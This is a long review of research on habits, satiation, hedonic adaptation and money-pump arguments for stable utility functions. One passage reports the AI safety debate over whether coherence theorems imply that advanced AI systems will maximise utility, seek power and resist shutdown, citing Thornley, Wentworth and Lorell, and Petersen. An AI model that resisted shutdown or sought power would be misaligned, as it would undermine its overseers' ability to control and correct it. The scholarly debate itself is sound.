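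The higher estimates for whole economies may not reflect habits at all. In *Consumption Commitments and Habit Formation*, Chetty and Szeidl show that if households face costs when they adjust their spending, total consumption can behave almost exactly as if it depended on a habit stock. For example, if incomes rise but moving house is expensive, only a few families move each year. Total spending on housing then rises gradually, even though no family has formed a habit.

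People can also repeat choices to save mental effort. In Khaw and Zorrilla's *Deeper Habits* (2018), people decided whether to buy individual assets, with no cost of switching and all the relevant information available. Their past choices still influenced later ones in a way that habit-formation models couldn't explain, and Khaw and Zorrilla concluded that people were avoiding the effort of reconsidering each time. In a laboratory experiment by Matyskova, Rogers and colleagues, past actions affected later ones only when following the habit was useful. A fixed taste for repetition should have affected later actions even when the habit wasn't useful.

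Byrne, Goette and colleagues (2021), in *The habit-forming effects of feedback*, tested a similar idea on water use in showers. They gave households real-time feedback in cycles and compared two explanations of why its effects might last. In one, which follows Stigler and Becker, the effects last because of past consumption. In the other, feedback builds up attention, which fades when the feedback stops. The attention model predicted water use better.

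Some studies of individual households do find substantial habits. *Habit Formation and Keeping Up with the Joneses* estimates γ at 0.503 for American credit-card holders' own past consumption and 0.290 for that of their reference group. Zhou (2019) also attributes most of the habit to people's own consumption, and about 17% to other people's. Zhou estimates that a habit loses about two thirds of its strength in a year, so about a ninth of the effect of a luxurious year would remain two years later. Yang (2025), in *How Urban Households' Consumption Reflects Their Habits*, found habits in Taiwanese spending, though some items behaved like durable goods.

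Looking at what products contain may help detect habits. Auer (2026), in *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?*, examined households' purchases of breakfast cereal. For each household, Auer tested whether any utility function over characteristics such as sugar could explain the purchases, first without memory and then with memory of the previous period. Where prices allowed such a test, adding memory made more households' choices consistent with the model and reduced the remaining violations. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the model without memory is a special case of the model with it, so adding memory can never make the fit worse. The test also allows past sugar to either raise or lower the value of more sugar, so a better fit doesn't show whether people crave it or tire of it.

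### Lasting changes in circumstances

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a major prize draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than matched players, and the difference lasted for more than a decade with no sign of fading, although money is the standard example of something people supposedly get used to. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

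According to *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, a summary from Lindqvist's institute, SOFI, the questionnaire asked people separately how happy they were and how satisfied they were with their lives nowadays. Winners who are still richer than they would have been without the win have reason to be more satisfied, and a utility function that depends only on present wealth predicts this. Adaptation could explain the smaller effect on happiness, but the survey took place at least five years after the draw, so we can't tell whether the winners' happiness rose and then fell or never rose much.

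With illness, mood can recover while the preference for health remains. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe a survey of patients with a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. The patients reported moods similar to those of other people. Yet when asked to imagine that they had ten years to live, they would typically give up 18 months of them to have normal bowel function. If those mood ratings measured the utility behind their choices, they would have been giving up 15% of their remaining lives for almost nothing. (Which of the two measures should count for welfare is a separate question.)

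### Values relative to recent experience

How much a person values something can also depend on what else they have recently seen. In 2017 Mel Khaw, Paul Glimcher and Kenway Louie asked people how much they would pay for various snacks, before and after long runs of snacks that they valued either highly or very little. People offered less for the same snacks after seeing highly valued ones than after seeing low-valued ones. Because they were only bidding on the snacks, a satiation stock based on consumption can't explain the difference. The difference fits divisive normalisation if the divisor includes recent values, though dividing every snack's value by the same number leaves their ranking unchanged.

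Learning can change the ranking as well. In 2021 Sophie Bavard, Aldo Rustichini and Stefano Palminteri published experiments in which people learned by trial and error which of two symbols gave more points. In one pair, the symbols gave 10 points with probabilities of 75% and 25%. In another, they gave 1 point with the same probabilities. People then chose between symbols from different pairs. They often preferred the better symbol from the 1-point pair to the worse symbol from the 10-point pair, even though the first was worth only 0.75 points on average and the second 2.5.

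This makes sense if they remembered each symbol's value as a share of the largest payment in its pair, which gives 0.25 for the first symbol and 0.75 for the second. A range model based only on the present menu can't explain the mistake, because the first symbol is clearly better on that menu. The agent must have kept a value it learned in an earlier context.

### When repetition increases liking

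Repetition can also increase enjoyment. In experiments published in 1968, Robert Zajonc found that people rated nonsense words, unfamiliar characters and photographs of faces more favourably when they had seen them more often. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. It can occur with food too. Redden cites a study in which people came to like an unfamiliar yogurt more after eating it every day for a week.

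Stigler and Becker's consumption capital can explain why enjoyment rises with repetition, since a listener who gets to know a piece of music enjoys each hour more. Learning can also explain it, if people are cautious about unfamiliar foods until they have found them harmless. A satiation stock cannot explain it, nor can a habit that is subtracted from consumption. If a song improves over the first few plays and then becomes tedious, the explanation needs at least two effects, one that grows early and another that eventually outweighs it.

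### Whether people foresee the change

The smoker in Becker and Murphy's model knows how today's cigarettes will affect her cravings next year. Most people are worse at predicting their tastes. Projection bias is the tendency to assume that future tastes will resemble present ones more than they will. In 2007 Michael Conlin, Ted O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang reported that people who ordered winter clothes from a catalogue on colder days were more likely to return them. Cold weather on the day of the order affects how attractive a coat looks, but should hardly change how useful it will be over the winter.

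Redden reports similar mistakes about satiation. People underestimate how quickly they will tire of a product once they own it. They also choose a massage without breaks, although breaks slow the decline in enjoyment. Loewenstein and Ubel note that healthy people expect to be much unhappier with kidney failure or paraplegia than patients with these conditions say they are.

Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolutionary Optimality of Decision and Experienced Utilities*, suggest why natural selection might produce agents who don't foresee their own adaptation. They assume the brain can generate only a limited range of utilities and confuses options whose utilities are very close. Utility is then more useful if it rises most steeply over the outcomes a person is likely to face. Suppose a forager finds 10 to 20 fruits a day and could move to a valley where she would find 100 to 110. After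 the move, her utility should adjust so that she can tell 102 from 107. But if she foresaw this adjustment, she might expect to be no happier in the valley and so stay where she was. The argument shows that unforeseen adaptation could be useful, but it isn't evidence that human utility evolved this way.

Projection bias can't be the whole explanation, because people sometimes expect too much change. The yogurt eaters had predicted that they would like the yogurt less by the end of the week. Redden also reports that people expected the same snack every week to become more tedious than it did. In 2019 Ed O'Brien published experiments with films, games and a museum exhibition in which repetition often reduced people's enjoyment, but by less than others had predicted.

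A model can fit people's choices and still be wrong about how their tastes change. If someone switches restaurants because she expects to be bored, her choice may fit a model with a satiation stock, in which past consumption lowers enjoyment, even if she would have enjoyed the old restaurant just as much. To distinguish expected boredom from an actual decline in enjoyment, researchers have to measure both how much people expect to enjoy something and how much they later enjoy it.

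### Changes in experience and changes in ratings

A woman who rates her local bakery's bread 8 out of 10 might rate it 5 after a month in France. She may enjoy it less, or she may enjoy it just as much but rate it lower because she can now imagine better bread. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* (Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues, 2022) notes that psychologists have argued since at least 1961 about whether apparent adaptation is sometimes only this kind of relabelling.

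Relabelling probably doesn't explain most of the results with food. If the students had simply become stricter after lunch, they should have lowered their ratings of all eight foods by similar amounts. They also ate much less of the food whose rating had dropped. Rolls and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.68 between the change in liking and how much students ate in the second course compared with the first. This figure combines students who got the same food again with those who got a different one, so it partly reflects the difference between the two groups and doesn't show that each student's rating precisely predicted her appetite.

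Tasting several foods could still exaggerate the drop in liking. According to the psychologist Martin Yeomans, some studies have found a larger drop when people evaluate several other foods before the meal than when they evaluate only the food they are about to eat. Part of the drop may then come from contrast between the foods, so the measured satiation effect would depend on which foods were tested.

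*The reward positivity is insensitive to reinforcer devaluation* (2025) reports that people rated a food as less pleasant and less desirable after eating it, while another food stayed about as pleasant as before. But the reward positivity, an electrical brain response to rewards, did not change with the food's value. The ratings could exaggerate the loss of value, or the brain response may register that a reward has arrived, regardless of its current value.

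Studies of happiness and life satisfaction usually have no equivalent of the second course. Researchers can at least ask what people would give up to change their circumstances, as with the colostomy patients. The answers show how much people still want the change, but not whether their mood has really recovered or they now mean something different by a good mood.

### What has to be remembered

We can tell whether a model needs a memory by comparing people who are in the same condition now but have different pasts. If two equally thirsty people want water equally, whatever they drank last week, the model needs only their present thirst. But two equally full students, one of whom ate sausages and the other cheese on crackers, will tend to prefer different second courses. A single measure of fullness can't represent this, so the model needs a separate record for each food, or for each flavour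 and texture, though the records may only need to last the afternoon.

To explain the behaviour of the men in the refugee camp, a model needs a record of past experience that lasts for months. The same is true for people who are still tired of a song three weeks after hearing it. For the symbols from rich and poor pairs, the model must instead include what each symbol was originally compared with, because that affects the later choice. For the jelly beans, the record must depend on how people categorise what they eat.

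A model doesn't need a memory to explain the lottery winners' lasting satisfaction, because they may still be richer than they would have been. It also doesn't need one to explain the colostomy patients' wish to be cured, since they still have the condition. It is less clear whether a model of household spending needs a memory. A memory of other people's consumption seems to help predict spending, but a memory of the household's own consumption adds almost nothing on average.

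## Whether an agent without one stable utility function loses by it

What people choose depends on the menu and on what they have recently consumed, so a single fixed utility function over goods often fails to describe their choices. It might still describe how they ought to choose. The usual argument is that an agent without such a function would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers call this a money-pump argument, and how strong it is depends on why the agent lacks the function.

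### Paying to go round in a circle

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the first published example, which dates from 1955. A dean can offer a professor three contracts:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

Suppose the professor chooses the higher rank when the salaries differ by $500, but the higher salary when they differ by $1,000. He then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. He starts with A. The dean charges him $20 to exchange it for C, $20 to exchange C for B, and $20 to exchange B for A. The professor prefers each new contract to the one he gives up, but he ends up with his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

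This assumes that the professor's preferences stay the same throughout and that he will pay a little for any improvement. Both assumptions are fairly harmless, since someone who prefers C to A should be willing to pay at least a cent for it. It also assumes that he judges each trade as if it were the last, which is much less reasonable. Suppose he knows all three offers in advance, and knows that the meeting ends when he refuses one. He can see that if he accepts the second offer, he will also accept the third and end up with A, having paid $60. If he refuses the second, he keeps C, having paid only $20. He prefers that outcome, so he refuses.

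Foresight doesn't protect him from every series of offers, though. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the "Upfront Money Pump" puts the fee first. With the dean's contracts, it works like this:

1. The professor can pay $20 to keep A, which ends the meeting.
2. If he refuses, he can exchange A for B free of charge.
3. If he refuses again, he can exchange A for C free of charge or simply keep A.

He would take C at the last step, so his choice at the second step is effectively between B and C, and he would take B. His choice at the first step is then between A for $20 and B for nothing, and he pays the $20. If he had refused all three offers, he would have kept A for free. A longer series of offers can make such a person pay over $1,000,000, provided that adding a penny to every option doesn't change his preferences.

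Gustafsson accepts the objection that the professor is right to pay, given what he would do later, but blames the preferences that make those later choices so unhelpful. A professor who could stick to a plan would refuse every offer and keep A. Gustafsson rejects this solution because he thinks only the options still available should guide a choice, whatever the agent planned or turned down earlier.

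The argument is about possible situations, but most people with cyclic preferences will never meet someone like the dean, who knows the professor's preferences and controls the order of the offers. A simpler objection doesn't require an exploiter. If the professor could choose freely among the three contracts, he would prefer another to whichever one he took. Gustafsson thinks the 1955 example may have been meant to make only this point. The objection applies to several of the models that explain menu effects, since range weights, margins and sequences of criteria can all produce cycles.

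### Preferences with gaps

A tenant who can't rank a quiet flat against a bright one doesn't have cyclic preferences, but she may still lose money. Suppose she lives in the quiet flat and swaps it for the bright one, which she likes no less. She then pays €10 to swap back, because €10 isn't enough to settle the comparison. She now has her old flat and €10 less. Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump, where a "souring" is the same option made slightly worse. She never took something she liked less than what she had, but she could have refused either swap, so a landlord who hopes to earn the fee might move her to the bright flat and never collect it.

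She can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down, which is roughly the policy in Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Once she has given up the quiet flat for free, she won't pay a fee to get it back. The policy never makes her act against a preference, because she didn't prefer the quiet flat with the fee to the bright one. Thornley's proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows all the offers in advance and that she can predict her later choices.

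Gustafsson suggests a different precaution. She should refuse the first swap, because it might lead to a loss and can't lead to anything she prefers to her own flat. But a more elaborate series of offers takes advantage of exactly this caution:

1. She can pay €10 to stay in the quiet flat, which ends the offers.
2. If she refuses, she can pay €20 to stay.
3. If she refuses again, she can have the bright flat for free.
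4. If she refuses that too, she can have the bright flat for €10 or stay where she is for free.

At the last step she might choose either flat. If she refused the third offer, she might therefore end up paying for the bright flat, and she could not get anything she prefers to having it for free, so she would accept. At the second step she might then pay the €20 or wait for the bright flat. Refusing the first offer is therefore risky, so she pays €10 to stay in her own flat.

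Under Thornley's policy she pays nothing. She refuses the first offer and then can't pay €20, because that is worse than the €10 offer she has just refused. At the third step she either takes the bright flat or refuses it. If she refuses it, she can't pay €10 for it at the fourth step, so she stays where she is.

*Money-Pump Arguments* rejects policies of this kind because they let the past influence a choice. Once she has left the quiet flat, the fact that she could have kept it is a sunk cost. This would be a strong objection if the policy made her give up something she preferred. But her preferences don't settle the choice, so she needs some other way to decide, and one that protects her from paying fees seems better than tossing a coin. The policy does require her to remember what she has turned down.

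The argument matters particularly in AI safety, where researchers have often claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent will do something self-defeating unless it maximises expected utility. From this they infer that advanced AI systems will be maximisers, and may therefore seek power and resist being switched off. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none proves the original claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem identifies which preferences an expected utility function can represent, and isn't about losses. The Complete Class Theorem does show that policies which don't maximise expected utility are dominated, meaning that another policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they need assumptions such as the one about sunk costs. Gustafsson's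 arguments for transitivity and independence also assume completeness, so they don't apply to this tenant.

John Wentworth has argued both sides of this question. In *Why Subagents?* he held that nobody can exploit a committee of subagents who each have a veto. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that such a committee still loses, because its members miss gains they could secure by signing a contract. In their example, John and David share a pizza and receive random offers to change the topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom.

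Under the contract, each of them gives up his veto with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The utilities below come from the example, and the shares are an illustration:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility | Share with vetoes | Share with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 40% | 30% |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 30% | 30% |
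| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 30% | 40% |

John's average rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and David's from 1.9 to 2.0. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like these has a reason to fill them until it has a single utility function. They list several weak points in their argument, including that John and David must expect the same offers and that the two look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

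The loss also depends on the agent vetoing swaps between options it can't rank. An agent who can't rank anchovy against mushroom or pepperoni, but is willing to make unranked swaps, can go from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni without any contract. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) offers theorems to show that incomplete preferences needn't lead to dominated choices, contrary to what Wentworth and Lorell claimed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with the critics and suggest building AI systems that are consistent within a particular task but have no overall utility function. The argument from losses therefore seems much weaker against incomplete preferences than against cyclic ones. Among agents with incomplete preferences, it mainly counts against those who, like the tenant attached to her present flat, refuse every change that makes anything worse.

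### What competition prevents

The man who switches from pie to brownies when he hears about the crème caramel also looks easy to exploit. Suppose he would pay €1 to exchange brownies for pie when those are the only desserts, and €1 to exchange pie for brownies when there is also crème caramel. A waiter could earn €2 a round by repeatedly telling him that the crème caramel has run out, and then that the kitchen has found more.

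But if the café next door offers the same exchanges for 50 cents, the waiter has to charge less, and so on until the fee only covers the cost of carrying the plates. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv 2007) shows that competition protects consumers with unusual preferences in much this way. In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with, although a monopolist could have exploited her. An earlier version (Yariv and Laibson 2004) adds transaction costs, such as the cost of carrying the plates. Losing series of trades are then plausible only if people are wrong about their own future behaviour.

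The result allows people to have any beliefs about what they will do later, but it assumes time-separable preferences, in which the value of one period's consumption doesn't depend on consumption in other periods. It therefore excludes agents with habits or satiation, and it doesn't specifically address menu effects. Competition also does little to protect shoppers from decoys. A shopper may pay a fair price for a laptop that she would have ranked second if the shop hadn't displayed a worse version of it. She may then have the wrong laptop even though nobody has used a money pump against her.

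Laibson and Yariv's result also weakens the argument that people must have utility functions because the market would otherwise have ruined them. As *Safety in Markets* points out, the absence of such losses doesn't by itself distinguish standard preferences from others.

### Being pumped or buying variety

A woman has a jazz record, and a shop will swap it for a blues record, or swap it back, for €1 each time. After a month she is bored with jazz and pays €1 for the blues record. A month later she is bored with the blues and pays €1 to get the jazz record back. Like the professor with his contract, she now has what she started with and less money, in her case €2 less.

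If the only outcomes are "jazz record" and "blues record", she has paid €2 for nothing, but the swaps can be worth the fees if the outcomes are three-month histories. Suppose a month with a record is worth €10 to her after a rest from it, and €6 when she has just spent a month with it. Three months of jazz are then worth 10 + 6 + 6 = €22. Jazz, blues and jazz again are worth €30, so she gains €8 for €2 in fees.

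Wentworth handles such cases by splitting each state according to how the agent reached it. His example in *Why Subagents?* is someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Counting New York as two states, one for each route, removes the cycle. Unlimited splitting would excuse the professor too, but splitting is justified for the record, because being tired of a record is a good reason to value it less. In any case, *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that preferences stay the same throughout each pump.

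Offering all the trades as a package also helps tell the two cases apart. The professor would refuse to exchange contract A for the same contract and a bill for $60. The woman would accept two exchanges a month apart for €2, but she should refuse if both took place within five minutes, because she wouldn't have had time to get bored with the blues. If she paid even then, boredom couldn't explain it, and the shop would be using her as a money pump.

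She can still lose by misjudging her tastes. If a familiar month is really worth €9.50, three months of jazz are worth €29, and she would have been €1 better off without the exchanges. A café could also give her excellent coffee for a month and raise the price once she has a habit she didn't foresee. In both cases a consistent utility function wouldn't correct her mistake about the future. Gustafsson likewise doesn't treat exploitation by someone who knows more than the agent as a sign of irrationality.

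### Valuations before and after adaptation

If someone's valuation of the same thing changes, a doctor or government that wants to help has to decide which valuation to use. A utility function over whole histories settles this in simple cases, because it ranks histories the same way before a habit forms as after. It doesn't settle cases where people's choices conflict with their feelings or with their other choices.

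Loewenstein and Ubel call the utility that explains choices "decision utility" and the quality of people's feelings from moment to moment "experience utility". Daniel Kahneman proposed basing public policy on experience utility, because a standard based on choices can't show that anyone has chosen badly. People do choose badly. In one study, people had to choose between two operations for colon cancer:

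| Result | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|
| Cure without complications | 80% | 80% |
| Survival with one of four complications | 0% | 4% |
| Death | 20% | 16% |

More than 90% of people preferred each of the complications to death, yet most chose the first operation.

But experience utility gives strange results when people adapt. Patients with kidney failure or paraplegia report moods fairly close to those of healthy people, so a government that looked only at mood would have little reason to prevent either condition. The patients disagree, and many people on dialysis would give up over half their remaining years to have working kidneys again, even more than the colostomy patients would give up.

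Healthy people might fear illness because they don't expect to adapt to it. Loewenstein and Ubel tested this by asking people to think about how their feelings after past events had faded. The exercise raised people's estimates of the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputation, but it had no significant effect on how much of their lifespan they would give up, or how much risk of death they would accept, to avoid such conditions. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that people want to be healthy for reasons besides mood. One reason Loewenstein and Ubel mention is the range of things a healthy person can do, even if she never does most of them. Their wine connoisseur has a similar reason not to become a novice again, although she enjoys an ordinary glass less than a novice does.

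The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose keeping choice as the standard but discarding some choices. In Loewenstein and Ubel's account, they exclude a choice if psychology or neuroscience shows that the person was misperceiving, misinformed or miscalculating at the time. An alcoholic who has just had a drink may ask others to keep alcohol away from him, then demand some when the craving returns. If craving distorts his thinking, only the earlier request counts.

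Loewenstein and Ubel doubt that anyone can identify such malfunctions in practice. Their example is a couple who intend to use protection during sex and then don't. It's hard to see how a brain scan could settle which decision to respect. They suspect that most of us favour the earlier decision because we think it would leave the couple better off, which means relying on experience utility again.

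The rule also leaves some conflicts unresolved. The man's brain may be working normally both when he chooses pie and when he chooses brownies because crème caramel is also available. If both choices count, we can't say that either dessert is better for him, and our judgement of his welfare has a gap like the tenant's.

Loewenstein and Ubel propose letting people decide, but only after telling them what life in each condition is like. For public decisions, they suggest that a random sample of citizens hear this evidence and then deliberate. This avoids treating paraplegia as harmless, but it doesn't give a formula for combining the two utilities, and they admit that the right mixture depends on the case. It is also hard to inform people neutrally. Patients make different choices depending on whether they hear about a treatment's risks or its benefits first.

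### Whether fading happiness is a mistake

Even if people's feelings shouldn't settle what is good for them, we can ask whether the feelings are appropriate. Gregory (2026), in *Take in Your Hen*, argues that if someone was overjoyed to get a permanent job and now hardly thinks about it, both reactions can be "fitting", even though the job is the same. She wasn't necessarily too happy then, and she may be happy enough now. A reaction is fitting if its object merits it, as a real danger merits fear. Whether a reaction is useful is a separate question. For example, laughing at your boss's bad joke may help your career, but the joke doesn't merit laughter.

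Gregory starts from the natural view that people should be happy to the extent that their circumstances are good. But happiness has a maximum and goodness doesn't, since any life could be longer and any world could contain more happy people. If the fitting amount of happiness depended on the share of all possible goodness that someone has, it would always be zero.

Suppose instead that happiness should rise in proportion to goodness up to some limit, and that realistic lives contain between 5 and 10 units of goodness. If the limit is 1,000 units, even the best of these lives merits only 1% of the maximum happiness. If the limit is 2 units, all of them merit the maximum, and nobody should be happier when things improve. Gregory concludes that the limit must change with people's circumstances. Clean drinking water, worth 4 units, might merit 80% of the maximum when it first arrives, but only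 55% once everyone is used to it.

The limit also has to move fairly quickly. If getting married merited near-maximal happiness for decades, a person would have little room to respond to later good news. Robson and Samuelson's evolutionary explanation of adaptation relies on much the same point.

The argument shows that some adaptation is fitting, but not that people adapt at the right speed. Gregory leaves open whether the limit should depend on what someone used to have, on what could easily have happened, or on what was likely. These standards can give different answers. Someone who has always been rich but could easily have lost everything last week should take her money for granted by the first standard and be delighted with it by the second.

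If Gregory is right, a change in someone's happiness needn't mean that she has changed her mind about how good something is. Likewise, someone who is no longer sad about her arthritis may be responding appropriately, and a cure would still be just as good for her.
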